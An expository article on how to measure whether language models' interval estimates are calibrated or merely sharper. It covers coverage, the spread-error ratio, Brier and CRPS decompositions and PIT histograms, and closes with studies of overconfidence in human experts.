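# Whether more capable language models are better calibrated or only make sharper predictions

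## What do coverage and sharpness measure, and how can they part?

Large language models can estimate quantities for which they have no exact figure, such as the height of a tower, the share of a country's adults who smoke, or next year's inflation. They can also state how far off an estimate may be, usually by giving a range and the probability that it contains the true value. The range is useful to anyone who acts on the estimate. Researchers have begun to test these ranges with tools that meteorologists developed for weather forecasts and psychologists developed for human judgment.

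A more capable model's estimates are usually closer to the truth, but its ranges may also be narrower, in which case the share that contain the truth need not change. McKenzie, Liersch and Yaniv (2008), in *Overconfidence in interval estimates*, found a similar pattern in people. Experts gave narrower and better-centred ranges than novices, but their ranges contained the true value about as often as the novices' did.

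Suppose that two language models, one small and one large, are asked to estimate the heights of the same hundred towers, giving for each a range with a 90% chance of containing the true height. For one tower, the small model estimates 300 metres, with a range from 284 to 316. The large model estimates 306 metres, with a range from 298 to 314. The tower is 310 metres tall, so both ranges contain the true height, and the large model's is half as wide. Over the whole list, the large model's errors are typically half as large as the small model's. Yet only 59 of each model's 100 ranges contain the true height, so the large model's estimates are more accurate but its 90% ranges are just as badly calibrated.

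### The terms

The single height is the model's *point estimate*, or centre. Some tests ask for a range only, and researchers then use its midpoint, as Qin and Andriushchenko (2026), in *QuantSightBench*, do when they measure the errors of language models that forecast numbers. The range is a *prediction interval*, and the probability it claims, 90% in this case, is its *nominal level*. (Many papers call the same thing a confidence interval or a credible interval.)

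*Coverage* is the share of intervals that contain the true value. Each tower counts as one if its height falls inside its interval and zero otherwise, and coverage is the average.

*Calibration* means agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. One fairly lenient test is whether coverage equals the nominal level. If a model's 90% intervals contain the true value for every European tower but only 80% of Asian ones, coverage on an even mix is 90%, though the stated probability is wrong for both continents. A somewhat stricter test compares coverage with the nominal level at several levels. Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues (2025) plot this comparison in *LLMs are Overconfident*. Points below the diagonal indicate that the intervals are too narrow, and points above it indicate that they are too wide.

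*Sharpness* is how concentrated a prediction is, so narrower intervals are sharper. In the standard account, *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness* (Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery, 2007) treats calibration as a joint property of the forecasts and the outcomes, and sharpness as a property of the forecasts alone. One could therefore compute the sharpness of the tower intervals before anybody had measured a tower, but checking their calibration requires the measurements.

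Coverage and sharpness are each of little use without the other. An interval from minus infinity to plus infinity always contains the truth, as Qin and Andriushchenko point out, but it is useless. Gneiting and colleagues simulated a less extreme case. In each round, the computer drew a number from a normal distribution (the bell curve) with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, then drew the outcome from a second normal distribution with the same standard deviation, centred on that number. One forecaster saw the first number and centred its forecast there. Another ignored it and issued the same broad forecast every time, based only on the long-run distribution of outcomes. Over 10,000 rounds, the informed forecaster's 90% intervals covered 90.0% of outcomes, with an average width of 3.29. The uninformed forecaster's covered 90.7%, with an average width of 4.65. Their coverage was nearly the same,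 but any user would prefer the informed forecaster because its intervals were narrower. Some statistical scores reward both calibration and sharpness.

*Overconfidence* means claiming more certainty than the outcomes justify. The psychologists Moore and Healy call this "overprecision" to distinguish it from other kinds of overconfidence, such as overestimating one's own performance. Intervals are overconfident when their coverage is below the nominal level.

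*Capability* is harder to define precisely. It means how well a model does across tasks in general, and researchers usually measure it with a composite of many benchmarks, which are standard tests for AI systems. The research organisation Epoch AI combines 41 benchmarks into one index that gives more credit for doing well on harder benchmarks. A single number is a simplification, though perhaps an acceptable one. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) cites work by Ilić and Gignac, who gave twelve tests to 591 models and found an average correlation of 0.73 between tests, with a general factor that correlated at about 0.6 with model size. Researchers still dispute how many other factors there are, and the answer depends partly on the statistical rule for keeping a factor. When no index is available, researchers use a model's size, generation or price bracket instead. *Bayesian Elicitation with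 LLMs* (Hobor, Brcic and colleagues, 2026) ranks models by product tier because the vendors do not publish the models' sizes.

### From stated spread to coverage

A short calculation explains how both tower models arrive at 59%. A model's error is the difference between the true value and its point estimate. We assume that these errors are normally distributed with mean zero (the model does not systematically guess too high or too low) and standard deviation s_err, which is the model's actual typical error.

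The model also states a spread, s_say, which is the standard deviation that its intervals imply. In a normal distribution, 90% of the probability lies within 1.645 standard deviations of the centre. A model that takes its own spread to be s_say will therefore give an interval that reaches 1.645 × s_say to either side of its estimate. (Read backwards, this gives s_say for any model that reports only intervals: divide the full width by 3.29.)

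The interval contains the truth whenever the error, in either direction, is no larger than 1.645 × s_say. Dividing the error by s_err turns it into a standard normal variable, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the condition becomes that this variable lies within 1.645 × s_say/s_err of zero. Statisticians write Φ(x) for the probability that a standard normal variable is at most x. Because the curve is symmetric, the probability of a value between −x and x is 2Φ(x) − 1. Hence

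coverage = 2Φ(1.645 × s_say/s_err) − 1.

Coverage depends on the two spreads only through their ratio, s_say/s_err, called the *spread-error ratio*. When the ratio is 1, coverage is 90%, as it should be. Below 1 the model is overconfident, and above 1 its intervals are wider than they need to be. For example, a ratio of 1.5 gives 99% coverage.

In the tower example, the small model has a typical error of 20 metres and states a spread of 10. The ratio of spread to error is 0.5, so coverage is 2Φ(0.82) − 1, or 59%. The large model has a typical error of 10 metres and states a spread of 5, so its ratio and coverage are the same. Coverage depends only on this ratio, so a coverage figure alone can't show how much a model knows about towers.

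The same ratio raises the miss rate by a larger factor at stricter nominal levels. For a 99% interval, the critical value is 2.576 instead of 1.645, and a ratio of 0.5 gives coverage of 80%. About 20 outcomes in 100 then fall outside the interval, rather than the nominal 1.

The ratio comes from weather forecasting. Forecasters run a model many times from slightly different starting conditions to produce a set of runs called an ensemble. They take the spread of the runs as the stated uncertainty and compare it with the error of the average run. *Rigorous uncertainty quantification of probabilistic AI weather forecasts with conformal prediction* (2026) defines the ratio as the square root of the average ensemble variance over the mean squared error, with a correction for the limited number of runs. It equals 1 in expectation if the real weather behaves statistically like one more member of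 the ensemble. Well-built systems can fall well below 1. *HRRRCast* (2025), which describes an AI model for regional weather, reports an average ratio of about 0.6 on selected variables. If the errors were normal and unbiased, that would correspond to 68% coverage for a 90% interval. Psychologists have used roughly the inverse of this ratio. *Precision and Accuracy of Judgmental Estimation* (Yaniv and Foster, 1997) divides the error by the width of the interval, so larger values mean more overconfidence.

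The formula's most important assumption is probably the one about bias. Suppose a model's errors scatter with a standard deviation of 10 metres and it states a spread of 10, but its estimates are 10 metres too low on average. Its coverage falls to 74%. An analyst who computes the typical error in the usual way, as the root of the mean squared error, gets 14 metres, and so a ratio of stated spread to typical error of 0.71. The analyst may well conclude that the intervals are too narrow, when the better remedy is to add 10 metres to every estimate. Dirkson and Buehner (2025), in *Are we misdiagnosing ensemble forecast reliability?*, note that weather forecasters run into this confusion too. Language models miss both because their intervals are too narrow and because their estimates are shifted. In *CausalDS* (2026), a benchmark in which AI agents estimate causal effects from data, 72% of the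 95% intervals that missed were well centred but too narrow, rather than centred on a shifted estimate.

Averaging can also mislead. Suppose a model's typical error is 10 metres on every tower, but it predicts a spread of 5 metres for half of them and a little over 13 for the rest. Its average predicted variance is exactly right, so its ratio is 1, but its 90% intervals cover only 78% of the towers. Dirkson and Buehner show, for a related reason, that a ratio of 1 is necessary but not sufficient for a reliable forecast. Checking coverage, width and error together is safer than relying on the ratio alone.

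### What greater capability might change

Now suppose the large model replaces the small one, and the typical error halves from 20 metres to 10. How coverage changes depends entirely on the spread that the large model gives.

| Model | Typical error | Stated spread | Ratio | Width of 90% interval | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small model | 20 m | 10 m | 0.5 | 33 m | 59% |
| Large model, calibration improves | 10 m | 8 m | 0.8 | 26 m | 81% |
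| Large model, only accuracy and sharpness improve | 10 m | 5 m | 0.5 | 16 m | 59% |
| Large model, overconfidence grows | 10 m | 3 m | 0.3 | 10 m | 38% |

Calibration improves if the ratio moves towards 1. In the table, the large model's ratio is closer to 1 than the small model's, even though its intervals are narrower, because its stated spread shrinks by less than its error does. With the small model's 33-metre intervals, its coverage would have been exactly 90%. The more the intervals narrow, the less a gain in accuracy improves coverage.

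If the stated spread shrinks in proportion to the error, accuracy and sharpness improve, but the ratio of spread to error and the coverage stay the same. This is the ideal result for a model whose ratio is already 1, and it is how the informed forecaster differs from the uninformed one in the simulation by Gneiting and colleagues. A model that starts with a ratio of 0.5 remains just as overconfident as before.

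The ratio can also fall, which means overconfidence grows. This happens in the table even though the large model is more accurate, so ranking the models by error alone would not show it. The ratio can also fall without any gain in accuracy, if a model's errors are large on some kind of question but its stated spread stays small.

Researchers have reported each of these patterns on at least one task. A rise in coverage alone is ambiguous, because a model can increase its coverage by making smaller errors or by stating wider intervals. The small model would also reach 81% if it widened its stated spread from 10 metres to 16, even if its height estimates were no more accurate.

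Users might reasonably disagree about the case of unchanged coverage. Someone who needs a single number for the height of a tower gets one that is typically off by 10 metres instead of 20, and has no reason to care about the interval. Many people who do look at the interval seem to prefer a narrow one. In an experiment described by Yaniv and Foster, people compared two estimates of the number of United Nations members in 1987, "140–150" and "50–300". Although they knew that the true number was 159, which only the wide range contains, 90% of them judged the narrow one better. A user who has worked out from past answers that the ratio is 0.5 can double every interval, which restores 90% coverage for both models, with intervals 33 metres wide from the large model and 66 metres wide from the small one.

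A user who takes the 90% at face value expects ten misses in a hundred and gets forty-one. McKenzie and colleagues describe an American manufacturer that planned the capacity of a new factory around its marketing staff's range for future sales. The range was too narrow, and the factory could not meet demand. A planner who builds to the top of a 90% interval expects to fall short one time in twenty. At a ratio of 0.5, this happens about one time in five with either model. A planner who switches to the more accurate model and trims the safety margin to match its narrower interval will fall short just as often, though by half as much on average.

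## How does forecast verification separate calibration from sharpness?

Meteorologists rank forecasters with a single score that depends on both calibration and sharpness, then split the score into parts to see why one forecaster did better than another. Researchers first worked out the arithmetic for yes-or-no events such as rain, where it is simplest.

### Proper scoring rules

A scoring rule assigns a penalty to each pair of forecast and outcome. The best known is the Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, and the penalty is the squared difference between that number and the stated probability. A forecast of an 80% chance of rain receives a penalty of 0.04 if it rains and 0.64 if it stays dry. A forecaster's score is the average penalty, so lower is better.

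The squaring has a purpose. Suppose that a forecaster believes the probability of rain is p but reports q. The expected penalty is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

The second term on the right does not depend on the report, and the first is zero only if q equals p, so the forecaster minimizes the expected penalty by reporting the probability they believe. This would not be true if the penalty were the absolute difference instead of its square. A forecaster who believed the chance of rain was 70% would then expect a penalty of 0.42 for reporting 70% and only 0.30 for reporting 100%.

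A scoring rule is *proper* if forecasting the true probabilities gives the lowest expected penalty, and *strictly proper* if no other forecast does as well. *Local scale invariance and robustness of proper scoring rules* (2019) describes this as a way of "keeping the forecaster earnest". That was the original motive, since the early scores were reward schemes for human experts. *Evaluating Density Forecasts* (Tsyplakov, 2011) gives another reason to use a proper score, which applies even to a computer model that may have no stake in the result. Suppose a user always takes the action that would be best if the forecast were right, and the forecast's score is the user's loss. Acting on the true probabilities gives the lowest expected loss, so any such score is proper.

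### Murphy's decomposition

A Brier score of 0.2 could come from a badly calibrated forecaster who knows a lot or from a well-calibrated one who knows less. Telling them apart requires grouping the forecasts by their stated probability and checking how often the event happened in each group. *A survey on how to assess and improve predicted class probabilities* (Silva Filho, Song and colleagues, 2021) reproduces a table that Hallenbeck published in 1920, which sorts 123 rain forecasts into ten bands. It rained after 8 of the 15 forecasts between 40% and 49%, or 53% of the time, so those forecasts were slightly too low.

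In 1973 Allan Murphy showed that the Brier score splits exactly into three terms that such a table supplies. Let P_k be the stated probability in group k, n_k the number of forecasts in the group, and f_k the share of them that came true. Let N be the total number of forecasts and f the base rate, which is the share of all the events that happened. Then

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty, where

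reliability = Σ (n_k/N)(P_k − f_k)²,

resolution = Σ (n_k/N)(f_k − f)²,

uncertainty = f(1 − f).

*Reliability* is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the observed frequency in each group. The name is confusing because larger values are worse, and a perfectly reliable forecaster has a reliability of zero. *Resolution* measures how much the observed frequency varies between groups. It is subtracted, so higher resolution improves the score. *Uncertainty* depends only on the events and is largest when the base rate is 50%.

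Suppose half of the events happen and each forecaster issues its higher and lower forecasts equally often. Uncertainty is then 0.25 for every forecaster.

| Forecasts | Share that come true | Distance of forecasts from base rate | Reliability | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0.5 | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 70% and 30% | 0.40 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.25 |
| 0.95 and 0.05 | 75% and 25% | 0.45 | 0.04 | 0.0625 | 0.2275 |
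| 0.99 and 0.01 | 75% and 25% | 0.49 | 0.0576 | 0.0625 | 0.2451 |
| 0.75 and 0.25 | 75% and 25% | 0.25 | 0 | 0.0625 | 0.1875 |
| 0.9 and 0.1, at random | 50% and 50% | 0.40 | 0.16 | 0 | 0.41 |

The forecaster who says 0.9 and 0.1 can tell likely events from unlikely ones, but overstates the difference. The two effects cancel exactly, so this forecaster scores the same as someone who knows nothing and always says 0.5. Bröcker (2009) proves in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* that a split of this kind exists for every strictly proper score when the outcome can take finitely many values. He also warns that when two forecasters are unreliable, either one can score better, even if one has all the other's information and more.

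The forecaster who says 0.95 and 0.05 improves the score from 0.25 to 0.2275. The whole improvement comes from resolution. Calibration is no better, because the forecasts are still 20 percentage points too extreme and the reliability term is still 0.04.

### Why sharpness is not resolution

For yes-or-no events, a forecast is sharp if it is close to 0 or 1. The table gives sharpness as the distance from the base rate. Resolution, unlike sharpness, also depends on the outcomes. The forecaster in the last row tosses a coin to choose between 0.9 and 0.1, and is as sharp as the one in the second row but has no resolution. Changing forecasts from 0.95 to 0.99 for the same events increases sharpness, leaves resolution unchanged and makes the score worse.

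Sharpness and resolution are the same quantity when a forecaster is perfectly reliable. P_k then equals f_k in every group, so the formula for resolution becomes the average squared distance of the forecasts from the base rate. This may be why writers mix up the names. Bröcker notes that resolution is "also called sharpness term". An overconfident forecaster's sharpness exceeds its resolution, because its forecasts are further from the base rate than the observed frequencies are.

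Resolution depends on how a forecaster sorts the events, whatever labels it attaches to them. Pohle (2020), in *The Murphy Decomposition and the Calibration-Resolution Principle*, makes the point with an addition to the simulation by Gneiting and colleagues, in which a computer draws a number and then an outcome centred on it. Pohle's extra forecaster sees the number but reverses its sign. If one takes each forecaster's central estimate and scores it by squared error, the same three terms appear:

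| Forecaster | Miscalibration | Resolution | Uncertainty | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informed | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Uninformed | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Sign-reversed | 4 | 1 | 2 | 5 |

The sign-reversed forecaster does far worse than the uninformed one, but it has as much resolution as the informed one, and anyone who notices the reversal can recover all of it by flipping the sign back. This is probably the most useful thing about the split. A user with enough past forecasts can correct miscalibration, but no relabelling of the forecasts will create information that they do not contain. (The correction is harder than it sounds, as Pohle concedes, because the pattern of errors may change and few forecasters have a long record to learn from.)

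The two terms can behave quite differently in real data. Pohle applied the decomposition to average forecasts of inflation and growth from the US Survey of Professional Forecasters. The forecasts showed no sign of miscalibration for either the current quarter or the next, but they were much worse for the next quarter because the forecasters had less information about it.

Analysts often use other measures of discrimination, such as the Gini score, which depends on how well the predictions rank the cases. Delong and Wüthrich (2026), in *Measures of predictive accuracy, miscalibration and discrimination*, show that this score weights errors in a way that depends on the predictor under test, so it measures two predictors by different standards. They recommend Murphy's terms instead.

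### Sharpness subject to calibration

Gneiting and colleagues proposed choosing between forecasters by maximising sharpness subject to calibration. They conjectured that following this rule far enough leads to the ideal forecast, which is the true distribution of the outcome given the available information. Whether the conjecture holds depends on the definition of calibration.

Tsyplakov proved it for a strict notion called *auto-calibration*. A forecaster is auto-calibrated if, whenever it issues a particular distribution, the outcomes follow that distribution. For yes-or-no events, this is the familiar condition that events given a 70% chance happen 70% of the time.

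An auto-calibrated forecaster who says 70% expects a Brier penalty of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49, or 0.21. Since 70% of those events happen, the forecaster's average penalty is also 0.21. The same holds for every other forecast, so we can calculate the forecaster's long-run score from the forecasts alone. That score measures sharpness because it is lower when the forecasts are more extreme (0.09 for a forecast of 90%, 0.25 for one of 50%). Among auto-calibrated forecasters, the one with the best score is therefore the sharpest. Under a proper score, no forecast based on the same information beats the ideal one, so the ideal forecast is the sharpest auto-calibrated forecast based on that information. The argument works for any proper score, and each has its own measure of sharpness.

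Tsyplakov was commenting on Mitchell and Wallis (2011), *Evaluating density forecasts*, which had objected that the simulation behind the principle was unrealistic. Tsyplakov thought the principle was correct but hard to use, because perfect auto-calibration may be unattainable and a proper score already balances calibration and sharpness. Pohle's version avoids this difficulty by combining the goals of low miscalibration and high resolution. It reduces to the original principle if miscalibration is zero.

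### The probability integral transform

Auto-calibration is even harder to check for numbers than for yes-or-no events, since a forecaster may never issue the same distribution twice. The usual test pools all the forecasts. For each one, the analyst computes the probability it gave to values at or below the actual outcome, called the *probability integral transform*, or PIT. In the earlier example, the tower was 310 metres tall, and the large model estimated 306 with a standard deviation of 5. The true height is 0.8 standard deviations above the estimate, and the PIT value is 0.79.

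If the forecasts are calibrated, the PIT values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so their histogram is flat. Gneiting and colleagues describe how to interpret departures from a flat histogram. A U shape often means the forecast distributions are too narrow, since too many outcomes land in the tails. A hump in the middle means they are too wide, and a slope means they are biased. The histogram also shows coverage. If it has 20 bins, the middle 18 hold the outcomes that fell inside the central 90% intervals.

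Both tower models state spreads half as large as their errors, so their PIT histograms would be strongly U-shaped, with about 21% of the outcomes in each end bin instead of the 5% expected from a calibrated model. The two histograms would be identical, because a PIT value depends on the error only after division by the stated spread. The histogram therefore can't show that one model is twice as accurate as the other, and neither can a coverage figure.

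A forecaster can produce a nearly flat histogram even when every one of its forecasts is wrong. Gneiting and colleagues included such a forecaster, based on an example by Thomas Hamill, that picks at random among three wrong distributions: one centred too high, one centred too low, and one too wide. The histogram is nearly flat because the errors almost cancel. The forecaster's 90% intervals covered 89.5% of outcomes, with an average width of 3.62, compared with 3.29 for the informed forecaster.

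The flawed forecaster in that example had wider intervals than the ideal one, but Gneiting and colleagues also constructed a case in which the flawed forecaster's intervals are narrower on average. Suppose that half of all questions are hard and half are easy. Given the available information, outcomes have a standard deviation of 1 on the hard questions and 0.25 on the easy ones, and the ideal forecaster states exactly those values. A second forecaster understates the difference, giving a standard deviation of about 0.79 on hard questions and 0.40 on easy ones. Its 90% intervals contain the truth on 81% of the hard questions and 99% of the easy ones, which averages 90%. If the distributions have a suitable shape, the errors cancel in this way at every nominal level, and the histogram is perfectly flat. The second forecaster's 90% intervals have an average width of 1.96, compared with 2.06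 for the ideal forecaster.

A flat histogram is therefore too weak a requirement to make the sharpness principle true. *On a Conjectured Sharpness Principle for Probabilistic Forecasting with Calibration* (Pal, 2009) presents a proof that forecasts with a flat histogram cannot have a lower average variance than the ideal ones. The example contradicts this, because its flat-histogram forecasts have an average variance of 0.39 and the ideal ones 0.53. The proof seems to assume that hard and easy questions are equally common at every point along the histogram, but in the example nearly all the outcomes in the outermost parts come from hard questions.

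Gneiting and colleagues considered two other notions of calibration, neither of which is sufficient by itself. *Marginal calibration* requires that the average of the forecast distributions match the overall distribution of outcomes, and *exceedance calibration* is a similar condition on thresholds.

### Scores for intervals and distributions

Proper scores also exist for numerical forecasts, and they do not have this weakness. The simplest is the *interval score*, or Winkler score, which is the width of the interval plus a penalty if it misses. For a 90% interval, the penalty is 20 times the distance between the true value and the nearer end. In general, the multiplier is 2/α, where α is the share of outcomes the interval should miss. With the tower at 310 metres, the small model's range of 284 to 316 scores 32 and the large model's range of 298 to 314 scores 16. If the tower were 320 metres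 tall, both ranges would miss, and the small model would score 32 + 20 × 4 = 112 and the large model 16 + 20 × 6 = 136.

The factor of 20 makes the score proper. Raising the upper end of the interval by one metre always adds one point to the penalty, but removes about 20 points if the tower is taller than that. Raising it therefore reduces the expected penalty until the chance of a taller tower falls to one in twenty, which is where the upper end of a central 90% interval should be.

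The *continuous ranked probability score*, or CRPS, judges the whole distribution. Take any height z. The forecast implies some probability F(z) that the tower is no taller than z, and the tower either is or isn't, so one can work out a Brier penalty for that yes-or-no question. The CRPS adds up the penalties over all heights:

CRPS = ∫ (F(z) − 1{x ≤ z})² dz,

where x is the true height and 1{x ≤ z} equals 1 if the tower is no taller than z and 0 otherwise. The result is in metres. If the forecast is a single number with no uncertainty, the CRPS is just the absolute error.

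Gneiting and colleagues give an equivalent form that is easier to work with. If X and X′ are two independent random draws from the forecast distribution, then

CRPS = E|X − x| − ½E|X − X′|,

where E stands for the average over the draws. The first term is the typical distance between the forecast and the truth. The second gives credit for stated uncertainty, without which every forecaster would do best to name a single value. For the tower of 310 metres, the small model's normal distribution scores 6.0 and the large model's 2.4. Their point estimates alone would have scored 10 and 4.

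In the simulation, the average CRPS was 0.56 for the informed forecaster, 0.61 for Hamill's and 0.78 for the uninformed one, although their coverage was almost the same. For the hard and easy questions, the score also correctly ranks the ideal forecaster, at 0.353, slightly ahead of the one with narrower intervals and a flat histogram, at 0.361.

### The normal case

If errors are normal and unbiased, the expected CRPS follows from the second form in a few steps. As before, s_err is the typical error and s_say the stated spread. The difference between a random draw from the forecast and the true value has two independent sources of variation, so its standard deviation is √(s_err² + s_say²). The average absolute value of a normal variable with mean zero is √(2/π) times its standard deviation, which gives the first term. Two draws from the forecast differ with a standard deviation of √2 × s_say,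 and half the average absolute difference comes to s_say/√π. Hence

expected CRPS = √(2/π) · √(s_err² + s_say²) − s_say/√π.

For any given error, this is lowest when s_say equals s_err, as it should be for a proper score.

The small tower model, with an error of 20 metres and a stated spread of 10, has an expected CRPS of 12.2. Correcting the spread to 20 raises coverage from 59% to 90% but lowers the CRPS only to 11.3. Halving both the original error and the original spread instead lowers the CRPS to 6.1 and leaves coverage at 59%. The CRPS is much more sensitive to accuracy than to this kind of overconfidence. The interval score penalises overconfidence more heavily because it depends on the forecast only through the two ends of the interval, where overconfidence does most harm. Correcting the spread reduces the small model's expected interval score by a third, from 125 to 83.

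Bias also affects the score, which makes calibration and sharpness harder to separate. *A new tool to understand changes in ensemble forecast skill*, by Leutbecher and Haiden, describes a similar normal approximation that the European weather centre ECMWF uses to explain changes in its forecasts. It expresses the CRPS in terms of error variance, spread-error ratio and bias. An upgrade worsened the score for tropical temperatures at one altitude by several per cent. Under the approximation, bias accounted for 86% of that change, larger errors for 14% and the spread for less than 0.1%.

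Leutbecher and Haiden also warn against tuning the spread of a biased forecast to minimise its CRPS. For the earlier biased model, whose height estimates are 10 metres too low on average with a scatter of 10 metres, a stated spread of about 15 metres gives the lowest expected CRPS. If a user later removes the bias but keeps this spread, the 90% intervals are too wide and cover about 98% of the towers.

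### Splitting the score for numbers

Hans Hersbach proposed the first widely used decomposition of the CRPS in 2000, for ensemble forecasts. The uncertainty term is the score of a forecaster who always issues the long-run distribution of outcomes. The reliability term measures how far the rank histogram, the ensemble's equivalent of the PIT histogram, departs from flatness. The resolution term is whatever remains. Siegert (2017), in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition*, objects that the resolution term can be negative, that an unreliable ensemble can produce a flat histogram and so appear reliable, and that the method does not indicate how to correct the forecasts.

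Siegert's alternative starts from the observation that Murphy's terms are differences between scores. Take the forecaster who says 0.9 and 0.1, with a Brier score of 0.25. Replace the forecasts with what actually happened, 0.7 and 0.3, and the score falls to 0.21. The improvement of 0.04 is the reliability term. A forecaster who always gives the base rate scores 0.25, and the gap between that and 0.21 is the resolution, also 0.04. Nothing in this depends on the Brier score, so the same recipe works for the CRPS:

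miscalibration = score of the forecasts − score of the recalibrated forecasts,

discrimination = score of the reference forecast − score of the recalibrated forecasts,

uncertainty = score of the reference forecast.

The score is again the first term minus the second plus the third. (*Miscalibration* and *discrimination* are the newer names for reliability and resolution.)

The analyst has to choose a reference and a method of recalibration, and these choices affect the results. Siegert applied this approach to 27 years of forecasts of European summer temperatures. Recalibration improved the CRPS only from 0.138 to 0.136 degrees, so the forecasts were already well calibrated. For the same forecasts, discrimination was 0.079 when the reference was the long-run distribution of temperatures, but only 0.043 when it was a simple forecast based on the previous summer.

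Choosing how to recalibrate takes more care. Murphy's method replaces each forecast with the outcomes from all the occasions on which the forecaster issued it. If no two forecasts are alike, each recalibrated forecast is the single outcome that followed, and it gets a perfect score of zero. The entire CRPS then counts as miscalibration, however good the forecasts were. Arnold, Walz and colleagues (2023), in *Decompositions of the mean continuous ranked probability score*, avoid this by requiring the recalibrated forecasts to keep the order of the originals. If one forecast puts more probability on high values than another, its recalibrated version cannot put less on them than the other's. With this constraint, no term can be negative, and the method still works when every forecast is different.

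For normal distributions, the terms are easy to calculate because recalibration means setting the stated spread equal to the typical error. Suppose the towers' heights have a standard deviation of 100 metres. A forecaster who gave this overall distribution of heights for every tower would have a CRPS of 56.4, which is the uncertainty term for all the models below.

| Model | Typical error | Stated spread | Coverage of 90% interval | Interval score | CRPS | Miscalibration | Discrimination |
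|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small model | 20 m | 10 m | 59% | 125 | 12.2 | 0.92 | 45.1 |
| Small model, spread corrected | 20 m | 20 m | 90% | 83 | 11.3 | 0 | 45.1 |
| Large model, calibration improves | 10 m | 8 m | 81% | 44 | 5.7 | 0.06 | 50.8 |
| Large model, only accuracy and sharpness improve | 10 m | 5 m | 59% | 63 | 6.1 | 0.46 | 50.8 |
| Large model, overconfidence grows | 10 m | 3 m | 38% | 90 | 6.6 | 1.00 | 50.8 |

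All three large models, including the one with 38% coverage, have about half the small model's CRPS. From the scores alone, a reader could tell that each large model is more useful than the small one, but not whether it is better calibrated.

The miscalibration term is meant to settle that, but it can mislead too. It is 0.92 metres for the small model and 0.46 metres for the large model whose spread shrinks in proportion to its error. The two models have the same coverage, so the lower value does not show better calibration. The term halved only because it is measured in metres and every distance in the problem halved.

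One remedy is to use a score without units. *Convolution of Scale Invariant Continuous Ranked Probability Scores* (Nane and Cooke, 2023) derives a scale-invariant CRPS to test how well calibrated human experts are. A simpler but cruder remedy is to divide the miscalibration term by the CRPS. This share is 7.5% for both the small model and the large model with the same coverage, 1% for the large model with 81% coverage, and 15% for the large model with 38% coverage.

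## Does expertise improve people's coverage?

Psychologists have tested people's intervals since the 1960s and usually find severe overconfidence. In a classic study by Alpert and Raiffa, which Yaniv and Foster describe, students gave intervals that were supposed to have a 98% chance of containing the true value, but 42% of the intervals missed it. For 90% intervals, McKenzie and colleagues put typical coverage between 30% and 60%. But most of these studies asked undergraduates about things they had little reason to know, such as the gestation period of an Asian elephant. People who know the subject might do better.

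The earlier evidence on experts, which McKenzie and colleagues review, was patchy. Russo and Schoemaker found coverage of 40–60% when managers gave 90% and 95% intervals about their own industries, but had no novices to compare them with. Önkal and colleagues compared professionals' and amateurs' predictions of exchange rates. The professionals' point predictions were better, but the two groups' intervals did not differ in coverage or width. Tomassini and colleagues found that auditors' 98% intervals covered 93% of account balances, but the auditors had first received detailed training in probability.

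### Experts and novices on the same questions

McKenzie and colleagues recruited 92 students at the University of California, San Diego (UCSD) and 43 information technology (IT) professionals. Everyone gave 90% intervals for the same 40 values, 20 about the university and 20 about the IT industry, and the researchers told them to expect about four intervals to miss the true value. Each group was expert on one set of questions and novice on the other. Without this design, other differences between the groups could be mistaken for effects of expertise, since the professionals were older and more of them were men.

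Half the questions in each set asked for a percentage, such as the share of UCSD students who were graduate students (13.9%). The other half asked for a quantity, such as the number of personal computers shipped worldwide in 2001 (134 million).

| Questions | Experts' coverage | Novices' coverage | Experts' errors | Experts' intervals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Percentages | 44% | 41% | Smaller | Narrower |
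| Quantities | 43% | 36% | Smaller | No narrower |

On the percentage questions, experts made smaller errors, which raised their coverage, but gave narrower intervals, which lowered it. The two effects nearly cancelled, and the remaining difference of three points was not statistically significant. If the errors were normally distributed, these coverage figures would correspond to spread-error ratios of 0.35 for experts and 0.33 for novices.

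The cancellation did not occur on the quantity questions. The experts were again more accurate, but their intervals were no narrower, and their coverage was seven points higher, a statistically significant difference. McKenzie and colleagues suspect that this result is the exception. The true values for the IT quantities averaged more than 27 billion, against about 12,000 for the university ones, and students may have struggled to make their intervals wide enough for such large numbers. This is plausible, but the experiment had no quantity questions of matched size to confirm it. Percentages are unusual too, because even someone who knows nothing about the subject can't be wrong by more than 100 points.

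Averaged over both kinds of question, expertise raised coverage by about five points, roughly a tenth of the gap between the novices' coverage and 90%.

The experts here knew their subject but had no practice at this kind of estimate. A UCSD student knows the campus far better than an engineer at Hewlett-Packard does, but rarely has to guess what share of students come from San Diego.

In a second experiment, McKenzie and colleagues asked 136 other UCSD students to predict the results for the percentage questions. The students correctly expected experts to give narrower intervals with smaller errors. They also expected experts' intervals to contain the truth 75% of the time and novices' 48%. Their guess for novices was fairly close to the actual 41%, but their guess for experts was 31 points too high. They made this mistake about their own group as well as about the professionals. Because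 people trust an expert's intervals more than a novice's, the expert's may mislead them more, even when both miss equally often.

### Why the intervals are too narrow

Yaniv and Foster's *Graininess of Judgment Under Uncertainty* (1995) proposes one explanation, which is that people who give estimates want to be informative as well as right. A listener can see at once how wide an interval is, but may wait years to learn whether it contains the truth. In their model, the listener dislikes both wide intervals and errors that are large relative to the interval's width. Widening an interval reduces the relative error but makes the answer less informative.

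This would explain the result for percentages. If everyone accepts about the same ratio of error to interval width, experts, whose errors are smaller, will give proportionally narrower intervals.

In their later paper, Yaniv and Foster put the same 42 general-knowledge questions to three groups of about 44 people. One group answered as if a friend had asked in casual conversation, choosing how precise to be. Another gave 95% intervals, and the third gave a best guess and a plus-or-minus error. Coverage was 55%, 43% and 45% respectively, and the first figure drops to 46% without the answers that marked the whole scale. The typical widths did not differ significantly, even though only the second group was asked for 95% intervals. The widths were still informative, because each person's wider intervals tended to go with larger errors, with average correlations between 0.71 and 0.82.

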